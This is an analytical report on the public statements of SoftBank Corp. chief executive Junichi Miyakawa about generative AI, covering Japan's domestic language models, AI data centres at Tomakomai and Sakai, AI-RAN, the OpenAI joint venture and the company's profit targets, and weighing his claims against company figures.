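# Junichi Miyakawa's public statements on generative AI as chief executive of SoftBank Corp.

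## Who is Junichi Miyakawa, and where has he spoken about AI?

Junichi Miyakawa is the president and chief executive of SoftBank Corp., a Japanese mobile carrier that also owns large internet and payment businesses. Since 2023 he has talked at length, mostly to investors and corporate customers, about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. He argues that Japan should have its own AI models and computing capacity, and that a telephone company is well placed to supply them.

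SoftBank Corp. had record revenue of 7.04 trillion yen in the year to March 2026 (fiscal year 2025, or FY2025), up 8% on the year before. Operating income was 1.04 trillion yen and net income was 551 billion yen, according to *第40回定時株主総会* (2026), the transcript of the company's 40th annual shareholder meeting. SoftBank Corp. was Japan's third-largest telecom operator when Miyakawa was appointed chief executive, according to Business Recorder's *Japan telco SoftBank appoints CTO Miyakawa as CEO*. Besides its phone business, it has LINE, a messaging app with more than 100 million monthly users in Japan, the web portal Yahoo! Japan, and PayPay, a smartphone payment service with about 73 million registered users. It also has an enterprise business that sells networks, software and, increasingly, AI to other companies, and whose revenue passed 1 trillion yen in FY2025.

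Miyakawa describes himself as a technology man. He founded a company at 26, ran start-ups for ten years and then joined SoftBank. SoftBank Corp.'s *Biography Junichi Miyakawa* lists him as chief technology officer from April 2006 at the mobile operator Vodafone K.K., which later became SoftBank Corp. In 2014 he went to the American carrier Sprint as technical chief operating officer, and in April 2017 he was back in Tokyo as chief technology officer. He told shareholders in June 2026 that he had held that post for 15 years, which is correct only if his time at Sprint is included. He succeeded Ken Miyauchi as chief executive on 1 April 2021. The company had announced the change that January in its *Notice of Change in President & CEO* (2021).

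Miyakawa was interested in AI before ChatGPT came out. In an interview that SoftBank Corp. (2021) published as he became chief executive, he was asked what he would focus on and answered, "In a word, AI". He added that he wanted to use it in a way that only an operating company could.

### SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group

Headlines often shorten two different companies to "SoftBank". SoftBank Group is Masayoshi Son's investment company, with its own accounts and strategy. Son spun out its mobile business, SoftBank Corp., in 2018 and had cut the group's stake to about 40% by January 2021, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank's Son to Step Down From Chairman Role at Mobile Unit* (2021). He gave up the chair of SoftBank Corp. when Miyakawa became its chief executive, but he stayed on the board with the title of founder and still takes questions at its shareholder meetings. At the June 2023 meeting,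 he said SoftBank Corp. made up about 15% of SoftBank Group's assets and most of the rest was in AI-related companies abroad (transcript in SoftBank Corp.'s *第37回定時株主総会*, 2023).

Son gave his fullest account of how SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group differ at SoftBank Corp.'s *第38回定時株主総会* (2024). When a shareholder asked about investment in new fields, Miyakawa said he would invest actively in AI, though not on Son's scale, and then referred the question to Son. Son said that SoftBank Corp. builds earnings steadily by serving users in Japan, and that its tens of millions of customers let it plan with some certainty. He said SoftBank Group looks for the next big move, mainly overseas, and accepts that it may fail. He mentioned losing about a trillion yen on WeWork, the office-rental company. He added that the two companies could still work together, as they had on PayPay, and that he expected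 generative AI to be the next big contest both in Japan and abroad.

In *CEO Message*, his letter in the company's annual report, Miyakawa (2023) made the same distinction between a "strategic investment company" and an "operating company". He also listed what he gets from the parent: AI news from around the world, Son's advice, and often the first call when a company in Son's portfolio wants to enter Japan.

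At SoftBank Corp.'s June 2025 shareholder meeting, a shareholder asked what stops SoftBank Group, the parent company, from benefiting at the expense of minority shareholders, since both companies are listed. Miyakawa said he thought conflicts of interest were unlikely because SoftBank Group invests globally, while SoftBank Corp. runs communications and online services mainly in Japan. He added that outside directors hold a majority on the board, and that any deal involving SoftBank Group above a certain threshold, which he did not give, first goes to a meeting that only outside directors attend (SoftBank Corp., *第39回定時株主総会*, 2025).

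The first half of that answer is weaker than the second. At the same meeting, Miyakawa had just shown shareholders a film about Crystal intelligence, an AI system for large companies that SoftBank Group and OpenAI had announced that February. SoftBank Corp. expected to sell it exclusively in Japan through a joint venture. SoftBank Group has invested heavily in OpenAI. When a parent owns part of its subsidiary's supplier, the parent and subsidiary can easily want different terms, even if their businesses generally differ. So a lot depends on the outside directors. Son, whom Miyakawa invited to comment, offered no further mechanism. He compared the companies to parent and child, and asked what parent would take food from a child.

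The relationship also puts some pressure on Miyakawa to talk about AI. In June 2026 a shareholder asked why SoftBank Group's shares were soaring while SoftBank Corp.'s were flat. Miyakawa credited Son's investments in OpenAI and the chip designer Arm. He suspected investors still saw SoftBank Corp. as a dividend stock in an industry that had stopped growing. He hoped to overtake the parent one day, though Son told him it would not be easy.

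### The long-term vision of May 2023

Miyakawa set out his plan for AI at the results briefing of 10 May 2023. The aim was to provide, by FY2030, the "next-generation social infrastructure" that a digital society would need. SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2022* (2023) shows that the briefing also covered the annual accounts and a new three-year plan. The slides, which the company posted with its *Earnings Results for FY2022* (2023), run to 101 pages.

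In the English account that SoftBank Corp. (2023) published, the argument was roughly that as AI improves, it will need far more data processing, which will need far more electricity. Japan does most of its computing in and around its big cities, so too much of the processing and electricity demand is concentrated there. The company would therefore spread computing evenly across the regions and run it on green energy. In his letter that year, Miyakawa explained that he had chosen the word "infrastructure" because he wanted the company to become an indispensable part of society, and he believed growth would follow.

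A few technical terms come up whenever he discusses AI. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. Its parameters are the numbers, typically billions of them, that are adjusted during training. The parameter count is a rough guide to a model's size but a poor guide to its quality. GPUs are chips that do very many simple calculations at once, and most AI models are trained and run on them. An AI data centre is a building full of such chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. The industry usually states a data centre's size in megawatts of electricity, because power tends to run short first.

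At the shareholder meeting in June 2023, Miyakawa said that data processing required about 6 exaFLOPS of computing power (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), equal to 14 copies of Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer. He projected that the need would grow more than tenfold by 2030 and more than two-thousandfold by 2050, to something like 30,000 Fugakus. Running those would take the output of 4,500 thermal power plants, he said, and Japan would have to raise its generating capacity to 7.5 times the level at the time. A projection 27 years ahead in this field is too speculative to count as a forecast, and Miyakawa himself thought the boom in generative AI might push the figures higher. He used the projection to argue that adding to the existing system would not be enough.

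He instead proposed a system with three layers. Large data centres in Hokkaido, Tokyo, Osaka and Kyushu, which he called "core brains", would handle the most demanding computing, such as generative AI. "Regional brains" would share the load across the country. Together with small sites close to users' phones, they would also handle tasks that need an immediate response, such as guiding a robot or a self-driving car.

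The phrase now attached to the vision, a "society that coexists with AI", seems to have become prominent between the May briefing and Miyakawa's June presentation. The company's English account of the briefing uses "digital society" and "super digitalized society", while in June Miyakawa talked about coexistence with AI throughout his presentation. He later claimed, in an undated English interview on SoftBank Group's website, that the company had foreseen such a society before GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. The 2021 interview is evidence of an earlier general interest in AI, but his word is the only evidence that the vision itself came before GPT-3.5, since he published it about half a year after ChatGPT appeared.

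He says that he reached it by working backwards. When he became chief executive, he drew up a ten-year business plan, decided what the company should look like at the end, and then asked what would have to happen first. The three-year plan of May 2023 was preparation. The company would first repair the profits that cuts in mobile charges had damaged, then invest in earnest. Yasuyuki Imai, then the chairman, told the 2025 meeting that counting back from a goal was how SoftBank Corp. worked.

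Miyakawa has not published his ten-year plan, so outsiders cannot check it. He told shareholders in 2023 that he had worked through what it would take to double, triple or quadruple profits, but was too embarrassed to show the plan before he knew whether it was realistic. In 2025 he said more frankly that he sets targets inside the company that people may or may not be able to reach, but talks in public about what looks achievable. His official figures are therefore best read as targets he thinks the company can meet. SoftBank Corp. met the 2023 plan's operating-profit target a year early, which is a good result but also what one would expect from a target chosen that way. He called the next plan's goal of 700 billion yen in net income for FY2030 conservative on the day he presented it to shareholders.

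### What he has said, and where to find it

Miyakawa speaks publicly on a fairly regular schedule. He presents results every quarter and takes questions afterwards. Each June he chairs the shareholder meeting, and the company publishes a full transcript. He also delivers New Year messages, gives keynotes at trade shows and at SoftBank World (the company's conference for business customers), writes letters for the annual report, and gives press interviews. In almost all of these, he is addressing people he wants to buy the company's shares or services.

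Most of the material is in Japanese, and the English material is thinner and less reliable. For the May 2023 briefing, the English sources are the company's summary, its news article, and a 15-page edited transcript sold for 54 dollars, Thomson StreetEvents' *Full Year 2023 SoftBank Corp Earnings Presentation Transcript* (2023). The news article gives the new profit target as 535 million yen, but the Japanese figure is 535 billion. The interview on SoftBank Group's site is undated, but it gives PayPay's user count as 66 million. The service passed 64 million around June 2024 and 69 million by May 2025, so Miyakawa probably gave the interview between those dates.

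The shareholder transcripts are the richest source, but SoftBank Corp. edits them. It cuts most of the shareholders' questions down to a heading, such as "On investment in data centres", so readers often cannot tell whether Miyakawa answered the question. It also adds words in brackets to fill gaps in his replies. The transcripts contain some errors. For example, the name of a director who joined the board in 2025 is written in different characters in the 2025 and 2026 transcripts. The company also chooses much of what is discussed. Shareholders sent in 70 questions before the 2026 meeting, and Miyakawa answered the nine that staff judged to be of most interest in the hall. He promised that answers to the rest would follow on the website.

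Other people's words are also easy to mistake for Miyakawa's. Each meeting includes long promotional films in which a narrator reads the company's script. After the 2025 business report, Miyakawa told the audience that its narrator was an AI voice. The description of the company's new battery as a world first, at the 2026 meeting, comes from a film. Son's remarks need the same care, because he tends to speak right after Miyakawa and makes bigger claims. In 2024, Miyakawa reported that staff had entered more than 160,000 ideas in six in-house contests on generative AI, and Son said that probably no other company in the world had done as much.

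## Why does he say Japan needs its own language models?

Miyakawa's reasons for saying Japan needs its own language models have changed more than the conclusion itself. In 2023 he was enthusiastic about the idea but gave little argument for it. He then argued that a Japanese model would handle the language and its customs better, and later that Japan should control its own AI. SoftBank has sold other companies' models throughout this period.

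### The first announcements

He seems to have first talked publicly about building a model on 10 May 2023, at the briefing where he presented the long-term vision. According to Bloomberg's *Japan AI Stocks Surge After SoftBank Joins ChatGPT Clone Race* (2023), he said the company had set up a new entity in March and picked about 1,000 people to develop a Japanese-language version of ChatGPT. He said "We are dead positive on ChatGPT" and "The ChatGPT party has started," but didn't elaborate on the effort's goals or progress.

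Asked about generative AI at the shareholder meeting on 20 June, Miyakawa said he had formed an in-house team with Z Holdings, then the parent of Yahoo! Japan and LINE. But in SoftBank Corp.'s transcript he also called the big models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google the *honmei*, the favourite to win. He wanted SoftBank Corp. to become the best user of generative AI in Japan. Son went further the same day, saying that Japan hardly led the world in technology any more, so the job was to bring in what others had developed, with SoftBank Corp. as the main partner. Neither argued that Japan needed its own model.

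Miyakawa gave his first real reasons on 4 August 2023, when he unveiled SB Intuitions, a wholly owned subsidiary that would develop language models specialised for Japanese. SoftBank Corp. (2023) reported that he pointed to the company's engineers, its huge number of customers and its AI computing platform, which he called the largest in Japan. The company was spending about 20 billion yen on that platform and expected 5.3 billion yen in subsidies. These points explain why SoftBank Corp. might be able to build such a model. His only point about whether Japan needs one was that a homegrown model would allow services that fit the country's business and administrative practices. At the same briefing he presented an alliance with Microsoft and said he would use other companies' models alongside his own.

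In its launch release, SoftBank Corp. (2023) said that SB Intuitions would manage data only in data centres in Japan. So the company cared about where the data was kept two years before Miyakawa made national control his main argument.

### Better Japanese

In June 2024, a shareholder asked what was special about SoftBank Corp.'s language model, which did not exist yet. According to the company's transcript, Miyakawa answered that the company was building it on Japanese from the start, so he expected it to understand Japan's business customs, culture and history, and to converse in a way that native speakers would find natural. He said this would set it apart from foreign models.

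Hironobu Tamba, the president of SB Intuitions, made the same argument at more length in SoftBank Corp.'s *Laying the foundation for the next leap by building a Japanese-based LLM*, an interview from around that time. He said a language model picks up the structure of the text it learns from. Foreign models learn mostly from English, so their Japanese can read like a translation. They may also reflect foreign habits. For example, a travel planner built on a foreign model might tell a Japanese customer to drive, when most people in Japan would take a train or a coach. Tamba also said a bank could lose its customers' trust if a model called a dormant account a "sleeping account", because the Japanese term contains the character for "sleep". At least in the English version of the interview, this example doesn't support his argument, because the mistake is in the English and a customer reading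 Japanese would never see it.

His point about data is better, because Yahoo! Japan has built up a vast amount of Japanese text to run its search service. Tamba said that the company had cleared the rights, that the text contained no personal information, and that collecting as much from scratch would take years.

The best evidence on the language argument comes from Tamba himself, and it is unfavourable. About a year later, in SoftBank Corp.'s *Sovereign AI as a growth driver*, he said the company's employees had tried Sarashina mini, the first model intended for customers. They regularly used ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, and he admitted that their initial feedback was tough. SB Intuitions then updated the model almost weekly, and satisfaction rose. But most of these testers were presumably native speakers, who should notice stilted Japanese. If the foreign models had sounded like translations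 to them, their initial feedback on Sarashina mini should have been better.

### Control over the technology

At the June 2025 shareholder meeting, Miyakawa made a different argument, this time about "sovereign" cloud and AI. He defined these as services where Japan holds sovereignty over the data, the technology and the operation, without depending on foreign laws or overseas infrastructure. The purpose was to let the state and companies use their most sensitive data with AI while keeping it safely in Japan. He said American firms had a near monopoly of Japan's cloud market, and American and Chinese models led the world in AI (SoftBank Corp. transcript).

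Tamba gave an example, which Miyakawa's presentation did not. If a manufacturer ran its production line with a foreign AI, a change in foreign law or a diplomatic crisis could suddenly restrict its use and stop the factory. In SoftBank Corp.'s interview, he also said that Japanese carriers used to run their own platforms, with handsets and content designed for their networks. Then foreign smartphone systems and app stores took over, and the money went abroad. In the earlier interview, Tamba had put Japan's "digital trade deficit", the gap between what it pays and earns for digital services, at 5.5 trillion yen for 2023. He feared that fees for foreign AI would widen it.

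This is a stronger argument than the one about language, since Sarashina only has to be good enough to fall back on, not better than GPT or Gemini. But the control is less complete than the word "sovereign" suggests. Tamba defined technological sovereignty as developing one's own model and deciding what data it learns from. That definition leaves out the chips, and SB Intuitions trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The sovereign cloud service that Miyakawa presented in November 2025 is a joint product with Oracle, another American company.

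In one answer at that November briefing, a speaker acknowledged that what the company calls sovereign is sovereign "only within the contract", and said the company also wants the capacity to verify the technology. The *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which records an interpreter's rather rough English, labels the speaker "Unknown Executive". It was probably Miyakawa, since he and his finance chief were the only executives introduced and the speaker mentions having explained the point to the government.

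In June 2025 he also showed shareholders a ranking of the world's leading AI and said his company's was the only entry from outside the United States and China. He did not name the ranking or say what it measured. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both had well-known models by then, so it would be surprising if a general ranking by quality included Sarashina but neither of them. It may have ranked models by size, where Sarashina does well, but that is a guess. Tamba's interview from the same year includes no test scores that could settle the question. The claim is therefore poor evidence that Sarashina is among the world's best models.

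### What SB Intuitions has built

The company has also stated its targets in terms of model size. According to SoftBank Corp., Miyakawa said in February 2024 that it aimed to complete a model with 390 billion parameters by the end of FY2024 and to reach 1 trillion after that. The model was to be multimodal, able to handle images, tables, graphs and code as well as text. SB Intuitions completed a larger model, with 460 billion parameters, within the year, though Tamba's account of it does not mention images or tables.

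SB Intuitions uses its 460-billion-parameter model to train a smaller one for customers. The large model, which Tamba calls a "teacher", contains a lot of knowledge but is slow and expensive to run, so the company uses it to generate training material for a "student", a technique called distillation. The student is Sarashina mini, which has 70 billion parameters. In June 2025 the company was aiming for a commercial launch by autumn. The launch was roughly on schedule, as Miyakawa said at the November briefing that corporate customers could connect their own software to Sarashina mini from 28 November.

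The trillion-parameter model is much further off. At the same briefing, the company said that training one on its existing computers would take years. It added that electricity and GPUs were both scarce, and that a listed company had to think of its earnings. Tamba has described a cheaper method, which is to train several 70-billion-parameter models in different specialities, combine them into one larger model, and continue training that.

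In June 2026 Miyakawa said a domestic language model was among the things his company had spent five years building (SoftBank Corp.'s transcript). SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Sarashina model, was three years old at the time. He did not say how many customers used Sarashina.

### Selling OpenAI's models as well

On 3 February 2025 SoftBank Group and OpenAI announced Crystal intelligence, and people began asking what SoftBank Corp.'s position on AI now was. Miyakawa responded a week later, "Our aim is to be the best at utilizing AI." He had told shareholders almost the same thing in June 2023. According to SoftBank Corp. (2025), he listed the company's own Japanese models, its partnership with Microsoft, Google's Gemini and the new venture with OpenAI as parts of one approach.

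He compared ChatGPT to a car that assists its driver, and Crystal intelligence to one that drives itself. OpenAI would own half of the joint venture, and a company set up by SoftBank Group and SoftBank Corp. the other half. SoftBank Group would spend $3 billion a year to deploy OpenAI's products across its companies, while SoftBank Corp. would pay only for what it used. SoftBank Corp. would try out Crystal intelligence internally before selling it, as it had done with the iPhone. The precedent is awkward because the iPhone, though it made a lot of money for SoftBank, was also part of the shift to foreign platforms that Tamba presents as the mistake Japan must not repeat.

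In June 2025 Miyakawa compared Crystal intelligence to the conductor of an orchestra. He said companies had been buying separate AI tools for separate departments, such as one to check contracts for the lawyers and another to translate papers for the researchers, which was like musicians each playing whatever they liked. Crystal intelligence would link the tools so that the company as a whole worked better. When a shareholder asked about the product, he said the two companies were still discussing what exactly to make, and that the film he had shown was roughly what he expected.

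Miyakawa hoped to set up the joint venture by the end of July 2025, but it launched in November. By then OpenAI had delivered an early version, and he said his engineers had told him it belonged to a different world from ChatGPT Enterprise. He had only glanced at it and had not used it yet. According to The Japan Times, he predicted that the services would "completely change" the speed of business. He also saw a risk in connecting the software directly to the company's systems, so the company was building a separate test environment. Satoru Kikuchi, an analyst at SMBC Nikko Securities, suspected that SoftBank Corp. would end up paying most of the $3 billion. The company replied that its payments so far were very small and that it would not start anything that cost more than the work it replaced.

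The company's executives have given more than one rule for deciding which model does which job. Tamba says a foreign model is fine for summarising general information, but the more confidential the data, the stronger the case for Sarashina. At the November briefing, the choice depended on difficulty and cost. OpenAI's models would do academic-level work, and the company's own would do jobs like call centres, which need less ability and can use a cheaper model.

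These rules conflict when a task is both difficult and confidential, and Crystal intelligence is made for such tasks. In the June 2025 film, it draws on a company's past negotiations, its finances and what people are saying in other meetings. Under Tamba's rule, a domestic model should do that work, but SoftBank Corp. plans to use OpenAI's technology. Miyakawa could reply that servers in Japan and a good contract would protect the data. Those measures would deal with leaks, but not with the danger at Tamba's factory that a foreign supplier stops the service.

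In June 2026, a shareholder again asked about the relationship with OpenAI. Miyakawa called OpenAI a very important partner and one of the best AI companies in the world. But he said the technology was moving so fast that it was important to choose the AI that best suited each customer's purpose. Son added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the three main contenders. Neither mentioned Sarashina in that exchange.

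This makes sense for a company that sells and installs AI, since it can earn money whichever model customers choose. It also limits his case for domestic models to a more modest claim, that Japan should have one available, mainly for sensitive work, while foreign models do much of the rest.

### Public money and the case against

The Japanese government has since backed the idea with far more money than the 5.3 billion yen subsidy that Miyakawa announced in August 2023. Chen (2026) reported in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that it is committing up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) over five years to a domestic foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. A consortium headed by SoftBank leads the project through a new company called Japan AI Foundation Model Development Corp. The first 387.3 billion yen comes in fiscal 2026, and the rest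 depends on progress. The government wants to rely less on American and Chinese AI and to make Japanese manufacturing more competitive.

Miyakawa did not mention the project at the shareholder meeting on 23 June 2026, about a week before Chen's report. His closest remark is from November 2025, when a journalist asked how the government should support AI computing. Miyakawa had heard that South Korea was providing about 1 trillion yen in subsidies, and said Japan should provide twice as much. He added that the state and private companies each had to do their part.

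One objection to this spending is that others may soon give away similar models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has built strong models for comparatively little money and lets anyone download them. When an interviewer asked Tamba about DeepSeek's low costs, he answered that the company's success supports his strategy. He said its clever step was to have an AI write the questions and answers used in the final stage of training, which people used to write. SB Intuitions does something similar with its teacher and student models, but the method needs a powerful teacher, and building one still takes a lot of computing.

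That reply is incomplete, because the teacher model doesn't have to be Japanese. A company in Japan could download a foreign open model, train it further on Japanese text and run it in a Japanese data centre. Its data would stay in the country and nobody abroad could switch the model off. Tamba thinks extra training does not get rid of the unnatural Japanese, and he worries that foreign developers could change their licences and cut SB Intuitions off from future models. The licence concern is the stronger argument, but it supports keeping model-building skills in Japan more than building the largest model possible.

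Miyakawa's own figures strengthen the objection. In June 2026, while warning about cyberattacks, he told shareholders that an open model had taken 33 months to match GPT-3, but that one might match OpenAI's latest security model in only about five. If free models are only months behind the best ones, a domestic model has to improve very quickly to be worth choosing over them.

In November 2025, Daisaku Masuno, an analyst at Nomura Securities, asked where the demand for all this computing was, given that many Japanese companies already used American AI. The executive who replied, again unnamed in the *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, pointed to the GPUs that Sarashina was using and said things would look very different in a year. He named no customers. He was also disappointed that no other Japanese company was making a similar effort.

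Miyakawa gave his most interesting defence earlier in that session, when a journalist asked how Sarashina mini differed from its rivals. He conceded that SoftBank Corp. was behind OpenAI, and blamed time and money, not technology. He added that developers may one day run short of new training data, which would give anyone still building models a chance to catch up. This is a coherent reason to keep going with a weaker model, but it depends on the leaders slowing down, and he did not say when he expected that to happen.

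## Why does he want a telephone company to build AI infrastructure, and how does he say it will pay?

SB Intuitions trains Sarashina on SoftBank Corp.'s own computers, but Miyakawa is building far more capacity than one model needs. He also wants to supply computing to the rest of Japan, and his first argument is that the country has so little of it.

### Power, land and time

At the June 2024 shareholder meeting, Miyakawa said the big American technology companies were building AI data centres of several gigawatts at a single site. Japan had only ordinary data centres, which totalled about 2 gigawatts, according to SoftBank Corp.'s transcript. He said that if the gap kept growing, Japan would be late in putting AI to use, and that this must not happen.

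Tokyo and Osaka did not have the power for more computing, which was another reason for Miyakawa's 2023 plan to spread it across the regions. The company chose Hokkaido for the first site, which would have a capacity of up to 300 megawatts, run on the island's renewable energy and open in FY2026. It was also developing software called xIPF to make several sites of a few hundred megawatts work as one. The plan needs such software because the GPUs that train a large model constantly exchange data, and distance slows them down. Miyakawa did not say how well xIPF dealt with this slowdown.

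The other obstacle was time. He said a new data centre took three or four years at best, and lately five or six, counting the land, the building and the power equipment. That was why he wanted Sharp's factory in Sakai, which already had cooling and a large power supply. Sakai is in Osaka Prefecture, but the factory's existing supply gets round the electricity problem he had described in Osaka.

SoftBank Corp. held the ground-breaking ceremony for its Hokkaido site, in the city of Tomakomai, in April 2025, and had bought the Sakai land and buildings by June. It now plans 140 megawatts at Sakai, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026). The computers there would match about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, and Tomakomai would have several times as much computing power, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025*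 (2026). The company previously had roughly 10,000 GPUs. Sakai and the 300 megawatts first planned for Hokkaido would total 440 megawatts, a fraction of the capacity of one of the American sites Miyakawa used for comparison. In a 2026 release from SoftBank Group, he said gigawatt-scale data centres in Japan would follow "as soon as preparations are in place", but gave no date.

His worries about electricity have also led the company into making batteries. In 2024 he said he wanted to produce energy eventually. At the June 2026 meeting he presented a zinc-halogen battery, to be made at Sakai from 2027, mostly from materials available in Japan. The company will use it first in its own data centres and base stations, and hopes for more than 100 billion yen in battery revenue in FY2030. Batteries let a site draw power when others need it less, which helps with peaks, but they don't generate electricity,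 so they don't help with an overall shortage.

A shareholder at the same meeting asked about putting AI data centres in space, where solar power is plentiful. Miyakawa, whose company has worked for years on satellites and on base stations that fly in the stratosphere, accepted that the idea made sense for power but said getting rid of heat in space was a hard problem. He expected Elon Musk to manage it eventually, but said SoftBank Corp. would not try soon because Japan still had too few data centres on the ground.

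Son added, according to SoftBank Corp.'s transcript, that electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of running an AI data centre, while chips and everything else account for the rest. Halving the power bill would therefore cut the total by only about 3.5%. This doesn't affect Miyakawa's case for Hokkaido, which is about whether a site can get power at all, not about the price.

### What a carrier has to do with it

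AI-RAN is the part of the plan that requires a telephone company. A radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. Those stations already need computers to process radio signals. AI-RAN would use computers that can both process these signals and run AI.

In June 2025, Miyakawa described three problems with doing all AI processing in a few large centres, according to SoftBank Corp.'s transcript: answers are delayed, a single fault can cut off many users, and the centres run into the limits of their power supply. He therefore wants to put AI computers in base stations all over Japan, and is developing the system with Nvidia. He had already named robots as a use in 2023, and a film at the 2026 meeting described another advantage for them: a computer in a nearby base station could direct a robot from a wider point of view than the robot's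 own. A carrier already has sites with power and network connections, while a newcomer would have to build or rent them.

This is a good reason for a carrier to build AI infrastructure, but so far it applies to very little of the spending. In May 2026 the company said AI-RAN was still in preparation, full deployment was "further ahead", and its investment plan included no large sums for it. The money is going into big data centres, which companies with no base stations also build.

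AI-RAN also does not set SoftBank Corp. apart from its closest rivals, NTT and KDDI, which have similar plans. Asked in May what advantage it had over them, the company said that any carrier would naturally think of distributed AI infrastructure, but that its edge was more than five years of work and its own software.

The best reason for a telephone company to build the large sites is probably financial. Miyakawa regularly points to the steady cash from phone bills when shareholders ask how he can afford AI.

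His description of the company has changed along with the plan. He inherited the slogan "Beyond Carrier" from his predecessor, Miyauchi, who asked him to see it through. It meant keeping the phone business as a base while growing in other fields, such as payments and online services. In June 2024 he talked about becoming a technology company that supports a society coexisting with AI. By June 2026 his term was "AI platformer", meaning roughly a company whose computing and AI services others build on. But he disputed the idea that telecoms had little room left to grow, pointing to newer kinds of 5G network for industry, according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank delivers record revenue, maps telco strategy beyond traditional services*.

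### The neocloud

A data centre's owner can make money from it in several ways. It can lease the building to a large cloud company, which brings its own chips. It can also buy the chips and rent out whole servers, known as "bare metal", but then the customer's engineers have to set everything up, which Miyakawa said takes weeks or months. A neocloud instead rents out GPU computing as a ready-made online service.

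SoftBank Corp. wants to be a neocloud. It said in May 2026 that leasing buildings brought low gross margins, and that it would earn more by installing the chips itself and selling a cloud service. Its software, Infrinia AI Cloud OS, lets customers start work at once and lets the company keep its GPUs busier by moving capacity between customers. "We're not just building data centers with GPUs," Miyakawa said in February, according to SoftBank Corp. (2026). He told the same briefing that only giants such as Microsoft and Google and a few neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius had anything comparable. AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 SoftBank Group Corp Earnings Call* (the title names the wrong company) records that he also planned to run the large data centres, the regional ones and the AI-RAN base stations on the same software.

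Infrinia's launch date is less clear. In June 2026 Miyakawa told shareholders that it would launch that October. In August SoftBank Corp. (2026) reported that a trial version was available in Japan and that he was aiming to launch services in FY2027. The later date may apply only to the United States, which he was discussing at that point, or the launch may have slipped.

He also told shareholders in June that the company would assemble AI servers at Sakai. Six weeks earlier, the company had said this was undecided. He gave economic security as the reason, saying that more customers wanted AI infrastructure made in Japan. A chip maker would supply the GPUs, and SoftBank Corp. would use robots to assemble the servers, keep some for its own use and supply others to the government and to companies. Domestic assembly gives Japan more control over what goes into the servers and who repairs them,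 but Japan still depends on foreign GPUs.

### The promise of 2024 and the plan of 2026

In June 2024 a shareholder asked how the company would earn back its spending on AI computing. Miyakawa answered that the whole world was fighting over GPUs and that renting them out would alone recover the investment. He said anything the company earned from AI software and services would be extra profit, and promised to give figures in the next medium-term plan.

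He presented that plan in May 2026 and told shareholders in June that its theme was the "harvest phase" of AI, in which years of investment would begin to pay off. The target is operating income of 1.7 trillion yen in FY2030, which he described as growth of 10% a year. That is about right, since reaching the target from 1.04 trillion yen in FY2025 takes growth of 10.3% a year. But operating income grew by only 5% in FY2025, and the May forecast for FY2026 was 1.1 trillion yen, or 6% more. If the company meets that forecast, growth will have to rise to about 11.5% a year over the following four years to reach the target.

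To reach its target, SoftBank Corp. has to add about 657 billion yen to its yearly operating income, most of which would come from businesses other than AI data centres. The data centres belong to the enterprise segment, which made 192 billion yen in FY2025 and is supposed to double that by FY2030. The segment would therefore supply about 29% of the increase, even counting the phone lines, security and other services it sells to companies. The rest has to come from other businesses, such as consumer phone service, PayPay, LINE and Yahoo! Japan. AI may raise profits there too, for example by cutting costs, but that differs from the claim Miyakawa made in 2024.

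The plan doesn't provide the figures needed to check whether GPU rental has paid for the GPUs. Its summary gives no total for what the company has spent on AI computing. Ordinary capital spending averaged 325 billion yen a year under the previous plan and is due to rise to 410 billion, but the company attributed the increase mainly to submarine cables and stronger base stations. In June, Miyakawa told shareholders about a 3.8 billion yen grant from NEDO, a government research agency, but that is for a new type of memory chip that a subsidiary hopes to have ready in FY2029.

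In 2026, SoftBank Corp. began to report a category called "Cloud & AI", which had revenue of 255.8 billion yen in FY2025, according to the company's *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026* (2026). That is under 4% of the company's total revenue, and as the category's name suggests, not all of it comes from AI. The summary gives profit only for the enterprise segment as a whole.

The plan leaves little spare cash. From FY2026 to FY2028, SoftBank Corp. expects 3.4 trillion yen in operating cash flow. It plans to spend 1.5 trillion on its telecoms network, 0.4 trillion on leases for base stations and 1.3 trillion on dividends, which leaves 0.2 trillion. It has also set aside up to 1 trillion yen for strategic investments, including AI. If it spends all of that, it will need about 0.8 trillion from other sources, such as loans, partners or asset sales. The company said in May that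 it would not carry all its AI investments on its own balance sheet, and that it would choose carefully when to speed up.

### What shareholders doubt

Miyakawa has funded some of the AI investment by holding the dividend flat. In June 2025 a shareholder asked why it had not risen along with profits. Miyakawa said he had asked himself whether keeping it flat during inflation was close to cutting it, but he saw so many chances to invest in AI that he thought taking them would do more for the company's value. For FY2026 he is raising the dividend from 8.6 yen to 8.8 yen a share.

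In June 2026 Miyakawa was first asked why good profits and a higher dividend had not lifted the share price. He said he felt ashamed that the Nikkei index had passed 70,000 while his company had been left behind, probably because many people doubted that its AI investments would ever pay back. He said the harvest had begun and he would soon be able to show results.

His best evidence of demand was that the computing capacity at Sakai had already sold out and that many customers were asking about Tomakomai. This is much better evidence than the use of the GPUs for Sarashina, which the company had pointed to in November 2025. But he did not name the buyers or give a price, and one large tenant can fill a data centre even if there is little demand from Japanese companies in general.

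Another shareholder raised the equity ratio, the share of a company's assets funded by its owners rather than its lenders. Miyakawa acknowledged that SoftBank Corp.'s ratio was lower than NTT's or KDDI's, but he did not think that alone made the company weak. He said the important things were steady cash flow, controlled borrowing and the ability to make necessary investments. He thought the company was still not aggressive enough. NTT had about 140 years of history and KDDI about 70, while SoftBank Corp. had been in telecoms for only about 25, so he said this was no time to slow down, though he did not mean the company should invest recklessly.

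The point about cash flow is a fair reply, but the one about age isn't, since a young company with a lot of debt is no safer than an old one. A low equity ratio leaves less room for losses if demand for GPUs falls or newer chips make the current ones hard to rent out, and steady income from phone bills only partly makes up for that.

### August 2026: faster growth and an American venture

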